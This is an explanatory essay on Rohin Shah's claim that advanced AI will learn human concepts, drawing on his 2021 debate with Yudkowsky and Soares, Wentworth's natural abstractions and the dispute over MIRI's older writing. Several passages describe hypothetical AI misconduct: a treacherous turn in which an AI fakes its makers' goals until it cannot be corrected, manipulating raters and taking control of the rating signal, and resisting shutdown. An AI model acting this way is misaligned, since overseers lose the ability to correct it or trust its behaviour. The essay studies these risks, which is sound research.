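# Rohin Shah's argument that AI will learn human concepts, and whether this makes alignment easier

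## What Shah claimed, and how strongly

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that pursue what their makers intend. One of the field's oldest worries is that nobody can describe what people value in enough detail for a machine to follow. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, has suggested that this difficulty may matter less than it seems, because an advanced AI will probably understand the concepts people use, since it needs them to predict the world. Training might then only have to connect the AI's goals to the right concepts.

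He made the suggestion in a text-chat debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the field's most pessimistic thinkers. Shah, whom the podcast TalkRL introduced as a research scientist at DeepMind and editor of the Alignment Newsletter, was more hopeful. The debate took place on 6, 7 and 13 November 2021, and Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, joined in. The log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, came out on 28 February 2022 as the last in a series of conversations. Most of it is about other matters, above all whether anyone could build a powerful AI that is corrigible, meaning that it would let its makers correct it or shut it down even if they built it wrongly. The remarks about human concepts amount to a few sentences spread over the three days.

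A concept, in this debate, is an internal representation that a mind or a network uses to group and predict things, such as "tree" or "deception". The other terms are easiest to explain with an example the two men built together, in which they imagined a much larger version of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games. In the first stage, pretraining, the system plays video games, predicts huge amounts of text and images, solves computer puzzles and does simple tasks with robots and webcams. After each attempt, a procedure called gradient descent slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers in the direction that would have reduced the error. In the second stage, fine-tuning, the system drafts replies to tweets and emails, and users say whether the replies are good, perhaps by comparing them in pairs. Gradient descent now pushes the network towards replies that users rate highly.

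Those ratings are the makers' specification, their way of showing the system what to aim at. The feedback function is whatever actually produces the ratings, and it includes the raters' mistakes as well as their wishes. Nobody in the example rates plans for building molecular machines, yet Yudkowsky was concerned about systems powerful enough to make such plans. A situation unlike anything in training is "out of distribution", and the ratings alone do not determine what the system will do there.

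### The first version, in 2019

Shah had given an earlier form of the idea in *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview on 6 August 2019 with AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. He was then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. His very rough guess was a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those most worried about the long-term future. His main reason was that AI would develop gradually, so researchers could find and fix faults along the way. He gave the point about concepts as his second reason and called it "a lot sketchier".

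Shah's argument began with what he called a toy picture, in which the world contains many features that a network could use to make predictions. A network that handles only a narrow set of cases can do well with features that fail elsewhere. For instance, if all its photographs of camels have sand in them, it can identify camels by looking for sand. People don't rely on such shortcuts because they have to deal with far more varied situations. If a network is trained on a wider range of data, the features that still work should be broadly similar to the ones people use. Shah mentioned an odd unit in the image classifiers of the day that seemed to detect "lemon tennis balls". He expected better systems to have features such as agency, wanting, deception, manipulation and causality. He doubted that the classifiers had a conception of three-dimensional space, and thought that one would be useful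 to an AI however clever it became.

Robert Long, one of the interviewers, asked why AI systems would stop at human features and not move on to better ones. Shah answered, "I think they would eventually," but he expected them to learn features something like ours first. He said he would be surprised if a system quickly got so far beyond people that it no longer reasoned in terms of agency or deception. He was thinking of systems perhaps ten times as intelligent as humans, which could help with the problems their successors would raise. He had no argument for much of this, calling it raw intuition that he hoped to be able to describe properly in a year.

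In 2019, Shah expected that learning human concepts would make AI easier to interpret. He cited Chris Olah, who studied image classifiers by searching for the picture that most strongly activates a given unit in the network. Shah thought that if an AI's features were more human-like, researchers might use similar methods to find a unit that responds when one person in a dialogue is trying to deceive the other. He did not say that shared concepts would make it easier to give an AI the right goal. Long remarked that things could still go badly even if people understood a system, and Shah agreed.

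In December 2022, Shah weakened even the claim about interpretation, saying that he still held it for systems from around 2018 but less so for newer ones. The newer systems' concepts already looked fairly crisp to him, and he thought further progress would probably complicate them more than clarify them.

### The debate of November 2021

In the debate, Shah moved from discussing how to read an AI's concepts to discussing their use as targets. On the morning of 6 November, he circulated a draft summary of Yudkowsky's earlier debate with another researcher, Richard Ngo. He agreed there that capable planning is dangerous when it serves a bad goal, but thought it "non-trivially probable" that the goal would be good enough to avoid catastrophe, even without much work on alignment.

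Yudkowsky pressed him that evening on how this could happen. In the tweet-and-email example, people train the system only where it is too weak to do harm or to fool its raters, but the tasks that matter most lie far outside that range. Shah accepted this, and said he saw no particular reason for the system to be safe there, but no huge reason for it to be unsafe either. He said he would not be greatly shocked if what people want is "natural" enough for a system to learn it from the safe tasks alone. He compared the opposite view to believing that a car trained only among blue cars must fail among red ones. Yudkowsky replied that he expected the system's planning ability to carry over to new situations and its corrigibility to fail there.

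John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default*, which Shah cited the next day, gives "natural" a more developed meaning. A natural abstraction is a high-level summary of the world that would be useful to many kinds of system. Shah asked why Wentworth's hope, that an AI might end up with good values in roughly this way, was bound to fail. Soares had offered a reason, arguing that every hard problem exercises a system's ability to plan, whereas human values are not contained in the problems, have no simple boundary, and are much further from the training. Shah replied that many human values are implicit in internet text, which a system learns to predict, and that training on human feedback is not very far from values.

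Shah also had a narrower goal in mind than teaching an AI all of human morality. In comments outside the debate, he wrote that "being helpful" seemed to him a natural concept too, and one more likely to stay beneficial as the world and people's values changed. He thought it would be enough for an AI to leave people in control and respect their preferences where those are clear.

Later on 7 November, Shah explained why he could not share MIRI's confidence in disaster. He said that whenever he tried to construct a watertight argument for doom, he found a rejoinder to it. If the argument was that human values are very complicated, he could reply that a superintelligence will certainly know about them, and "pointing at them shouldn't take that many more bits". If the complaint was that this amounts to praying for generalization, he could reply that the system may in fact generalize. He offered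 these replies to show gaps in the case for doom, not as a plan.

A bit is the information in one answer to a yes/no question. Shah didn't say how many bits would be needed, but a simple calculation shows why the number could be small. Suppose pretraining has left a network with a million concepts, and its makers want to pick out one of them. An ideal label is a correct yes or no on a case where half of the remaining concepts imply the wrong answer, so each label halves the list. Twenty such labels would be enough, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, and thirty would be enough for a billion concepts.

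A network with no concepts to choose from might instead have to learn an arbitrary rule over situations that differ in twenty yes/no respects. There are again about a million such situations, and the makers would have to label all of them because the right answer in one gives no information about the others. Most real concepts are less arbitrary, so the true saving in labels is smaller than the difference between twenty and a million.

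The twenty labels also have to be the right ones. If "honest" and "sounds honest to the rater" give the same answer in every training case, no number of those cases will distinguish them. The count covers only the choice of a concept. Yudkowsky and Soares thought the real difficulty was making the system pursue the chosen concept, which is called pointing or target loading. Less than half an hour before he spoke of bits, Shah had summarized their position for them, and Soares had called the summary passable. In it, Shah wrote that even perfect training on the right objective would not establish that the system wants that objective, because it could have learned some other aim that matches the intended one in training and differs from it later.

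Shah made his most direct statement on 13 November. Yudkowsky had said that a network trained on human feedback does not simply learn the function that people use to produce the feedback. Shah at first agreed and said he had about five contrived examples. Then, in the same message, he changed his mind and said that a system might learn that function closely enough for the errors not to matter much. He said an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would presumably understand people's concepts from pretraining, and asked whether it would be so shocking if "gradient descent hooks up those concepts in the right way". He added that he would not predict this of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, because it did not yet understand the relevant concepts.

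Because Shah left out GPT-3, his claim applies only to sufficiently capable models. If a weak model misses what its raters meant, that is evidence against the claim only if the model had the concept and training failed to connect it to the feedback. The claim is also about the feedback function, which differs from human values. A system that learned the function faithfully would also learn the raters' errors, which Yudkowsky considered fatal in a superintelligence. Shah hoped to improve the feedback by having people and AI systems judge together, so that the supervisor stays smarter than the system it supervises. One way to do this is debate, in which two copies of a model argue and a person rewards the better case.

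### How confident Shah was

In the same message in which he spoke of hooking up concepts, Shah said that this was not really why he was relatively optimistic. He was optimistic because he doubted that an AGI must be "very coherent in a way that would prevent corrigibility from working". A coherent agent acts consistently in pursuit of a single set of goals, which gives it a motive to avoid being switched off, since it would then achieve less. In 2019 Shah had already told AI Impacts that he expected AGI, if it came soon, to run on a mishmash of heuristics that nobody could neatly divide into goals and intelligence. If he was right, people might be able to correct an AI whose goals were somewhat off, and less would depend on pointing it at exactly the right concept.

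He was just as careful about what his arguments could show. On 7 November he clarified that in most of the cases under discussion he was claiming only that the systems were "not overwhelmingly likely to be unsafe", not that they were safe. He said he could not prove that the example with tweets and emails was unsafe, but did not strongly believe it was safe. He explained that many of his questions were about ways humanity might survive that would involve luck and reflect badly on civilization, but were not improbable enough to call a "miracle". In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), the discussion that followed the series, he explained that phrases like "maybe X happens" meant he gave X a non-trivial probability, not that he was predicting it.

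In the comments on the published log, Shah estimated the risk of doom in one such story. In it, developers scale up their systems and train them by debate, with no added safeguards such as tools for inspecting a model's reasoning, and the systems happen not to become ruthless planners before they can help make the world safe. Another commenter thought that such plain debate training would more likely than not produce a destructive AI. Shah replied that a 50% chance of doom in his story seemed plausible and that his own figure was maybe 30%, though "very unstable". That is a high risk for a story he told to show how things might go well, but the estimate applies only to that story and not to AI as a whole.

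On 4 December 2025, Rob Wiblin interviewed Shah on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Shah was by then head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and he stressed that the opinions were his own. He said he had seen no argument that catastrophic misalignment should be expected by default, but several that made it plausible, which he thought was enough to justify a great deal of work to prevent it. He accepted Yudkowsky's case as an argument that misaligned goals are plausible, but did not see how it showed that they are "extremely likely". He was also hopeful because he thought many of the problems would appear early enough for researchers to work on them. He did not mention shared concepts among these reasons.

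Wiblin asked Shah whether the good behaviour of current models reassured him. "I think not particularly," Shah said. He had always worried about systems that are better than people at the work people are supposed to check. Such a system might make arguments that its overseers struggle to follow, or think in "some sort of alien reasoning" that they cannot monitor, and they would then have to trust other AI systems to watch it. He thought current models did not do this, so success in aligning them was not much evidence about later ones. In 2019 he had granted that AI would eventually move beyond the features people use. Overseers would then have to deal with alien reasoning.

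## The objection that an AI can understand human values without adopting them

On 7 November Shah asked Yudkowsky and Soares to suppose that one of them became far more intelligent. Would he be incapable of planning how to help an alien civilization improve its world while leaving the aliens able to correct him? Shah thought their views implied that he would be, which seemed strange to him. Soares replied that he could certainly help: "I wouldn't be motivated to, but I'd be capable."

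Yudkowsky said much the same about the Babyeaters, fictional aliens who eat their own young. He knew what it would mean to help them on their own terms, but he would do it only if some outside power offered a big enough bribe, because he would rather they stopped eating babies. He didn't regard this unwillingness as a personal failing. The Superhappies, another fictional species, would understand the Babyeaters equally well and refuse for the same reason.

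These examples show that someone can understand values without being motivated by them, but they don't show that this will happen with an AI, because Soares and Yudkowsky already had goals of their own when they imagined meeting the aliens. Shah made this point later in the debate. He said that when he asked why an AI would have bad goals, people often answered by describing what it would do if it had them, which was circular.

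He did not dispute the distinction itself. He described the main remaining problem as "how to actually get the AI system to care about pursuing CEV" in a summary of MIRI's position that Soares accepted. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is Yudkowsky's name for what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Nobody can train a system on it directly, because nobody can compute it to produce labels. Soares noted only that the summary left out, among other things, the danger that the first serious failure would kill everyone.

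Soares had also said that MIRI had long planned to have the AI work out what people want, rather than to write out a list of good things. He thought this would get around people's inability to name their own values, if someone solved the other problems. The hard part, in his view, was aiming a powerful optimizer at anything at all. He and Yudkowsky gave three arguments that this is hard, and a reader can accept one and reject the others.

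### What the training tasks exercise

Soares argued that hard problems exercise planning but do not contain human values. He gave the example of a system that has to send a laser beam across a room without letting fog scatter it. The system must foresee obstacles and prevent them, and the same skill applies to people who might fill the room with fog. Soares thought this kind of planning had a simple mathematical core. The laser task gives the system no practice in caring what the people in the room want.

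Shah's answer about internet text and human feedback meets only part of this objection. Training on text can lead a system to represent human values, since it has to predict what people who hold them will write. But it can do so without sharing those values, just as it can predict the end of an angry letter without being angry. Feedback is better evidence for Shah, because fine-tuning rewards replies that people think serve them well, so those tasks do contain something like human values. Soares could still say that tasks of every kind exercise planning, while feedback covers only the cases that people can rate. Neither offered a way to measure how much that imbalance matters.

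### The evolution analogy

Yudkowsky's first argument is that a system may learn goals that merely coincided with its target in training. He bases this on the example of human evolution. Natural selection favoured only inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism leaves, including copies left by relatives it has helped. But it produced people who want food, sex, friendship and much else, because in the ancestral environment those wants usually led to more copies of their genes.

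Then people became more capable and changed their surroundings. Their abilities still worked far outside the conditions that had shaped them, but their wants matched genetic fitness much less well, and Yudkowsky expected the same of an AI. He had made the point about wants long before in *Thou Art Godshatter*, where he asked why evolution would create brains that invent condoms. A creature that cared only about its genes would have no interest in sex with birth control. In the debate, his examples were ice cream, which didn't exist when the human appetite evolved, and Moon rockets, which people built without calculating the effect on their genetic fitness.

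Shah agreed that this was a fundamental problem "in the sense of something that could go wrong", but not that it almost certainly would. Quintin Pope objected to the comparison with evolution in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He argued that evolution shaped the genome, which only indirectly shapes what a brain learns during its life, whereas AI researchers adjust the whole trained system directly. They can also penalize specific kinds of bad behaviour when they see them. Yudkowsky thought that gradient descent was a blunter tool than natural selection and would make alignment harder.

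The analogy also fits Shah's proposal badly because early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not have attached their motives to it. Shah was imagining a network that already has the relevant human concepts when fine-tuning begins. People who now understand evolution still use contraception, which shows that learning what shaped you need not change what you want, but they learned about evolution after their basic drives had formed. Evolution therefore can't show what happens when a system has the concept first and training can still act on its goals.

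### Learning the ratings too well

Yudkowsky's other argument starts from the opposite assumption, that training works and the system pursues exactly the function that produces its ratings, including the errors. Suppose people rate 10,000 replies from the tweet-and-email assistant, which might learn to pursue either what is good for the user or what the rater marks as good. The two goals agree on 9,800 replies, so those ratings favour neither. On the other 200, the raters make a predictable mistake, perhaps approving confident answers without checking the cited sources. A system pursuing the user's good would match the ratings 98% of the time, while one pursuing the rater's approval would always match them, so the feedback favours the wrong goal wherever the two differ.

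More ratings of the same kind would not help, since a million of them would include 20,000 that favour the wrong goal. A learner could keep "what is good for the user" and treat the 200 ratings that conflict with it as accidents, but it would then have to record which replies they applied to. Identifying 200 items among 10,000 takes about 1,400 bits, while picking one concept from a million takes about twenty. For a network that already understands how people misjudge things, "what the rater marks as good" could therefore be a far shorter explanation. Gradient descent doesn't explicitly search for the shortest explanation, so these figures indicate only which explanation training would tend to favour, not how strongly.

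A 2% difference may do little damage in emails, but a powerful planner seeking high ratings would have a reason to look for more cases like the 200. Yudkowsky imagined it testing a way of manipulating people and seeing the rating rise. It would correctly conclude that its objective included manipulating people and taking physical control of the rating signal, and further experiments would confirm this. He said that in about 2001 he had suggested that an AI should learn people's true values from flawed evidence, but that he had never found a reliable way to do it.

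A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* raised a related doubt, arguing that nobody knows whether a preference that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, seems to show in conversation is directed at things in the world or only at Claude's own inputs.

Shah proposes that people and AI systems judge together, which would reduce the raters' errors. In the example, an assistant that checked sources might expose 150 of the 200 bad replies, but the remaining 50 would still favour the wrong goal. If it exposed all 200, training would no longer favour either goal, because the two would agree throughout. The result would then depend on which one the system happened to adopt.

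Shah himself acknowledged that an AI might know things about its own thinking that its judges don't, just as a student can get away with plagiarism even when the teacher is cleverer, because the student knows where the essay came from. He thought further research could deal with this problem through debate between AIs, tools for inspecting their reasoning, and deliberate attempts to make them misbehave.

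Yudkowsky asked what people should do if two debating AIs each called the other's plan murderous. Shah replied that, if the training generalized perfectly, a chain of argument should exist that justifies a good plan in terms people can understand. Yudkowsky said he "flatly" disbelieved the whole scheme. He expected some other kind of AI to end the world before models trained on text, and then on human judgements of text, learned to do engineering at the level of a smart human. If he was wrong about that, he expected the scheme to fail when its makers trained a model to reproduce the combined judgement of people and AIs, but he didn't say how.

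His main answer was therefore a forecast about which kind of AI would become powerful first, and it left open whether a person and an AI could judge well together. The forecast has not held up well so far. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted AI reaching the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early.

### The dispute over MIRI's older writing

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, gave sensible answers to many ethical questions and usually did what people meant. Some people concluded that MIRI had been wrong about how hard it would be to get AI to understand human values. MIRI replied that it had never doubted that an advanced AI would understand them, and had always thought the hard part was making the AI care about them.

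Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, accepted that answer but said that MIRI had also presented a further problem, specification, as hard. He used the term to mean producing a function that people can consult to find out how good any outcome is. An AI might understand human values and still lie about them or stay silent. But GPT-4 judges outcomes when asked, and Barnett thought it was on the way to being about as reliable as an ordinary person. He claimed that specification was turning out to be easier than MIRI had said, not that GPT-4 cared about human values.

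One of the texts in dispute was Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), in which a man tries to save his mother from a burning building with an Outcome Pump, a machine that resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. It takes no instructions in English, so he sets it to increase her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body out. He could rule out explosions, but then she might fall from a window and break her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", because every such repair leaves out something else the man values.

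In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note saying that it misrepresents the essay to cite it as proof that he had expected superintelligences to struggle to understand people. He pointed out that the machine in the story, the Outcome Pump, is not an AI. He wrote that the essay was about how much information human values contain, which matters because that information is what someone must get an AI to want. The story supports him on understanding, since the Outcome Pump understands nothing and the plot doesn't depend on an intelligent machine being confused. But the man in the story cannot state what he wants in a form the machine can use, which is the problem Barnett was talking about.

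Bensinger's 2013 essay describes a genie that knows what people want but doesn't care. His argument depends on when a system acquires its goals. He imagined programmers writing the goals of a "seed" AI, which would then improve itself into a superintelligence. By the time it understood what they had meant, it would already be pursuing what they had written. Barnett observed that this genie cares too much about its instructions and ignores only the intention behind them. Language models learn a great deal about human concepts before fine-tuning shapes what they do, which is the reverse of the order Bensinger imagined. That removes one obstacle in his story, but the programmers still have to make the system want the right thing.

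Other passages that Barnett collected support both sides. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he discussed the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called it fairly realistic for a fictional portrayal of AI. Yet MIRI wrote in its technical agenda of the same year that an AI able to work out the intended goals must also be built to pursue them. MIRI also called it implausible, if not impossible, for people to write out their full intentions in code, and proposed that a system might learn values from data, as it can learn to recognize cats.

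The record therefore supports MIRI's account of what it said about understanding, as well as Barnett's claim that MIRI had also treated specification as a serious difficulty. How much GPT-4 has eased that difficulty depends on how good the specification needs to be. Barnett thought ordinary human judgement was a fair standard, and cited *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky defined success as an AI that would not "disassemble literally everyone", rather than one with perfect values. But a function can agree with people on nearly every ordinary case and still go wrong when a powerful optimizer searches for whatever scores highest. The 200 mistaken ratings would be a large flaw in such an optimizer's goal, even though they would be a small one in an adviser.

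A year later Barnett said he regretted his wording and restated his main point. Around 2015, he said, many people writing about AI safety had imagined systems that would pursue a slightly wrong goal to a disastrous extreme, whereas current language models usually carry out instructions as intended. His point concerns behaviour as well as knowledge, so MIRI's answer about understanding doesn't fully address it. However, the behaviour he describes is evidence only about current models in the situations where people use them.

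In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares emphasized what an AI cares about. In the book's online supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they argued that a few humanlike drives would not be enough for people to flourish, because the AI would have to care about exactly that. An AI with a strange version of curiosity, for example, might keep a version of humanity that it had edited to suit itself. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares why helpful chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude shouldn't give people hope, he again cited human evolution. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply from the AI company Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the AI safety community had no standard argument for its critics to answer.

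### Whether shared concepts could help a system deceive

A good grasp of human concepts might add to the danger. Suppose an AI has acquired some other goal and realizes that its makers will change that goal through training if they notice it. It has a reason to behave as they want until they can no longer stop it, which alignment researchers call a treacherous turn. To do this well, it has to know what they want. An AI with only a crude idea of honesty may give itself away in cases where that idea is wrong. But if it understands honesty as well as its makers do, it can answer honestly whenever they are likely to check, and get the same ratings as an honest system.

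In one scenario Yudkowsky described, a small system trained to predict text might acquire dozens of minor drives that together produce good predictions. As the system grew more capable, these drives might combine into a single goal other than good prediction, and it would keep predicting well only while it expected people to check. Shah counted the treacherous turn among the arguments for misaligned goals that he understood but did not necessarily accept.

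A system that knows its makers' goal would have a motive to fake it only if it also had a lasting goal of its own and enough awareness of its training to see the point of hiding that goal. The same clear concept that would help a dishonest system also gives gradient descent a better target for making an honest one. Shah's point about bits doesn't settle which is more likely, because "please the raters for now" may take no more bits to specify than "be honest with them". Better concepts make both the right goal and the wrong ones easier to reach, so whether they make alignment easier depends on whether the right goal gains more.

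## Whether AI systems form the same concepts as people

Shah's hope and the fear of a well-informed deceiver both assume that an advanced AI will have human concepts. The most developed case for this is the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different kinds of mind will form roughly the same high-level concepts because of how the world is structured. Its main proponent is John Wentworth, who in 2022 was an independent alignment researcher focused on formalizing abstraction (AXRP, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, 2022).

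### Wentworth's argument and his odds

*Alignment By Default*, the 2020 post by Wentworth that Shah cited in the debate, begins with an imaginary computer model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. The model would predict everything they do, so their values must be in it somewhere. But nobody could use those values as a target without knowing which patterns of molecules they correspond to. The same is true of trees in a molecular simulation of a forest. Yet real neural networks trained only to predict often have a single unit, or a simple combination of a few units, that responds to trees.

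Wentworth attributed the difference to limits on what a real network can store and process. It can't track every molecule, so it has to keep what helps it predict things elsewhere. The exact positions of the cells inside a tree make no predictable difference to someone across a field, because the motion of the air drowns out their effects. A natural abstraction summarizes the information about a thing that still matters far away, and it stays much the same however one defines "far away".

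Wentworth thought "human" was as natural a concept as "tree", and that people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. Human values look like a poor candidate for a natural concept because they are a jumble of drives that happened to help our ancestors reproduce, but Wentworth replied that a tree is a jumble too. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values.

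The system would still have to use that representation. Wentworth imagined training it on feedback so noisy that its existing model of human values was the easiest way to predict the ratings. The feedback would have to be good enough to pick out human values but too poor to reveal how the raters go wrong, and he admitted that there might be no feedback that meets both requirements. He was more doubtful about this step than about whether the AI would have the concept, and gave it a 10–20% chance if the first step succeeded. He put the whole path at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term, when AI systems would be designing their successors.

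He later explained that the 70% referred to the things people care about, and he raised it to at least 85%. He was less certain that "human values" themselves form a natural abstraction. Any careful observer of people might acquire the concept of liberty, for example, even though cultures disagree about how much it matters. Shah had a related reservation about the 2020 post. He expected a network to learn human values as something real, but doubted that they determine what to do in every situation, because moral philosophers disagree so much about unusual cases.

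### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when one mind can be sure that its concepts will translate into another's. They start from the fact that a baby can learn a new word from a handful of examples, which is far too little information to pick one meaning out of every possible way of sorting the world. The child must therefore have a short list of likely meanings before hearing the word. This resembles Shah's point about bits, although children have the same kind of brain as the people who teach them, and an AI does not.

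A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of a system and Λ a latent. The latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The first condition means that someone who knows the latent learns nothing more about either part by looking at the other. The second means that anyone can work out the latent from either part alone.

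Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, but you don't know this, and you flip it 1,000 times. If you get 356 heads in the first 500 flips and 343 in the last 500, you would estimate the bias as 0.71 from the first half and 0.69 from the second. The standard error of each estimate is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 0.02, so either half is enough to estimate the bias quite closely. While you don't know the bias, the first half helps you predict the second: you might start out expecting 250 heads in the second half, but after seeing 356 in the first, you would expect about 356 more. Once you know that the bias is 0.7, you expect 350 heads in the second half whatever happened in the first. The bias therefore meets the first condition exactly and the second approximately.

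Other summaries of the flips fail one of the conditions. A complete record of the first half makes the two halves independent, but nobody can reconstruct it from the second half. The fact that the coin favours heads is easy to recover from either half, but one half still helps predict the other, because a coin that favours heads could have a bias of 0.6 or 0.9. Some systems have no natural latent. If there are only three flips and each is a separate part, nobody can work out the bias from any one flip, and no other variable meets both conditions.

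The theorem concerns two observers, Alice and Bob, who have each built a model of the same system. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the observations, agree on how to divide those observations into parts, and each have latents that fully explain the connection between the parts. If Alice's latent is natural, she can be certain that it is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses. Any information that the two parts share has to pass through Bob's latent, since otherwise his latent would not fully explain their connection. Alice's latent can be recovered from each part, so it consists entirely of shared information, and Bob's latent must contain it.

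Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that under their assumptions only natural latents are guaranteed to have translations. Bob could use the complete record of either the first part or the second as his latent. Alice's latent is certain to be a function of Bob's in both cases only if she can recover it from each part separately, which is the second condition.

The result still holds when the two conditions are only approximately met. In one example, a woman flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

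Besides coin-flipping, their standard example is a gas at a steady temperature. You can work out the temperature from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing more about one portion by examining another far away. An AI that predicted the gas's behavior as physicists do, using latents that explained how its portions are connected, would therefore have the information needed to calculate the temperature, even if its training data never mentioned temperature.

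It might not have that information in a convenient form. Three researchers who reviewed Wentworth's earlier theory in 2023 pointed out that two representations can contain the same information even when nobody can feasibly compute one from the other, as with some methods of encryption. Wentworth agreed that his results left this out. The 2025 theorem also shows that a translation exists, but not that it is short. A complete molecular simulation would satisfy the theorem, although Wentworth's argument began with the difficulty of finding anything in such a simulation. This isn't enough for Shah's argument, because picking a concept from a million takes about twenty bits only if the concept is already one of the million.

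Wentworth and Lorell give a reason to expect convenient forms. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between the parts, so representing it should often be useful to a system with limited capacity. They offer this as an intuition, not a proof.

The reviewers also objected that the result depends on how one divides the world. They imagined two particles that are either both to the left of some point or both to the right of it, so each particle's position reveals which side the other is on. Physicists can instead describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and that shared information then disappears. Wentworth answered that physical influences act locally, which gives minds a strong reason to divide the world by place and time. The reviewers were not convinced that this rules out every reasonable alternative.

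The assumption of equal predictions fits an advanced AI less well, since people would want such an AI partly because it predicts better than they do. The theorem can still apply to parts of the world that the AI and people predict equally well, such as the behaviour of trees or gases, but it doesn't guarantee anything where the AI has noticed patterns that people have missed.

### What Yudkowsky thinks an AI would share with people

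In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (June 2024), Wentworth looked for the smallest change to his own beliefs that would lead him to Yudkowsky's conclusions. His best guess was that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. As evidence, he quoted item 33 of *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky calls an AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and says even GPT-3's contents are probably incredibly alien. Wentworth gave a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this.

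Wentworth considered a 99% probability of doom reasonable if AI systems do not form the same concepts as people. Human instructions would then not translate reliably into the AI's ontology, the set of concepts it uses to represent the world. An AI that wanted to keep humans around would rely on its own concept of a human, and might replace people with something that fitted that concept equally well but took fewer resources to maintain.

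Commenters on the post explored an extreme case, an AI that represents everything in terms of quantum fields. Its makers train it until it perfectly matches a philosopher's moral judgements. But it may have learned to predict the sound waves in one part of the room, or the contents of a computer's memory, rather than what the philosopher believes. Those predictions would match the philosopher's beliefs only while the philosopher is there. One commenter objected that reading a person's opinions out of the fields would be a core skill for any such system, because training would have tested it constantly. No real computer could run this AI, but the case shows why Wentworth cares about the form of a concept as well as the information in it.

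Yudkowsky took a milder position than item 33 when he replied in the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. He said he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expected less overlap in concepts about actions and what things can be used for. He expected much larger differences in reflective concepts, such as "easy to understand", whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own make-up. An AI with nothing like effort might lack that concept and instead sort problems by how well various kinds of method work on them. He still thought an AI might share the concept, because it might be general enough.

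He called corrigibility and human values "heavily reflective concepts", so the concepts that matter most for alignment would be among those that AI systems and people are least likely to share. Another participant gave two reasons for thinking that human values are reflective, which were that people care about how they feel as an end in itself and that they want some control over their own futures. By contrast, a robot that wanted only to reduce the amount of blue in the universe would barely need to refer to itself.

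Others answered that a fact about one mind can be an ordinary fact about the world for another. One wrote that anything closely tied to human behaviour is hard to predict without knowing what people want, so an efficient predictor should represent human values fairly explicitly. This commenter also expected the predictor to represent how those values would change with further thought, just as an adult who watches a young cousin grow up can often guess what the child will come to care about. Another observed that a person could learn what an alien species finds easy to understand without thinking as the aliens do.

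This is a good answer to the claim that an AI would lack the concept of human values, but it is weaker support for the idea that the AI would have one clear concept of them. What people do often differs from what they say they value, and both may differ from what they would want on reflection. Representing all three would be useful for prediction, so feedback would have to distinguish between them even though they agree in most ordinary cases. The commenter who made the argument about prediction also saw little reason to expect that these representations would shape the AI's own goals.

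About a year and a half later, Wentworth accepted that an AI would not use "easy to understand" internally as people do, though it might well use the concept to predict people. He had also come to suspect that corrigibility is not reflective after all. Yudkowsky defines it by asking how an AI would want another AI to behave if it were building one and knew it might make mistakes. Wentworth thought the resulting behaviour might be described more simply, without referring to the AI's view of itself.

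Yudkowsky thought he and Wentworth disagreed more about whether machine learning can reliably point an AI in a chosen direction, even when its ontology contains a good match for what its makers want. Wentworth doubted they differed much on this, because he did not expect that kind of training to do so reliably either. So Wentworth, the main advocate of natural abstractions, shares Shah's expectation that AI will learn human concepts but is less hopeful that fine-tuning can make use of them.

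Researchers at DeepMind were also divided over item 33. In 2022 eight members of its alignment team gave their views for *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, which lists the item among the most controversial. Four commented on it anonymously. One agreed with it for highly intelligent AI, and one disagreed because the natural abstraction hypothesis "seems likely true". The other two were undecided. One thought it depended on the details of the AI, and the other thought that what researchers knew about neural networks was too ambiguous to settle it.

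### Evidence from networks and people

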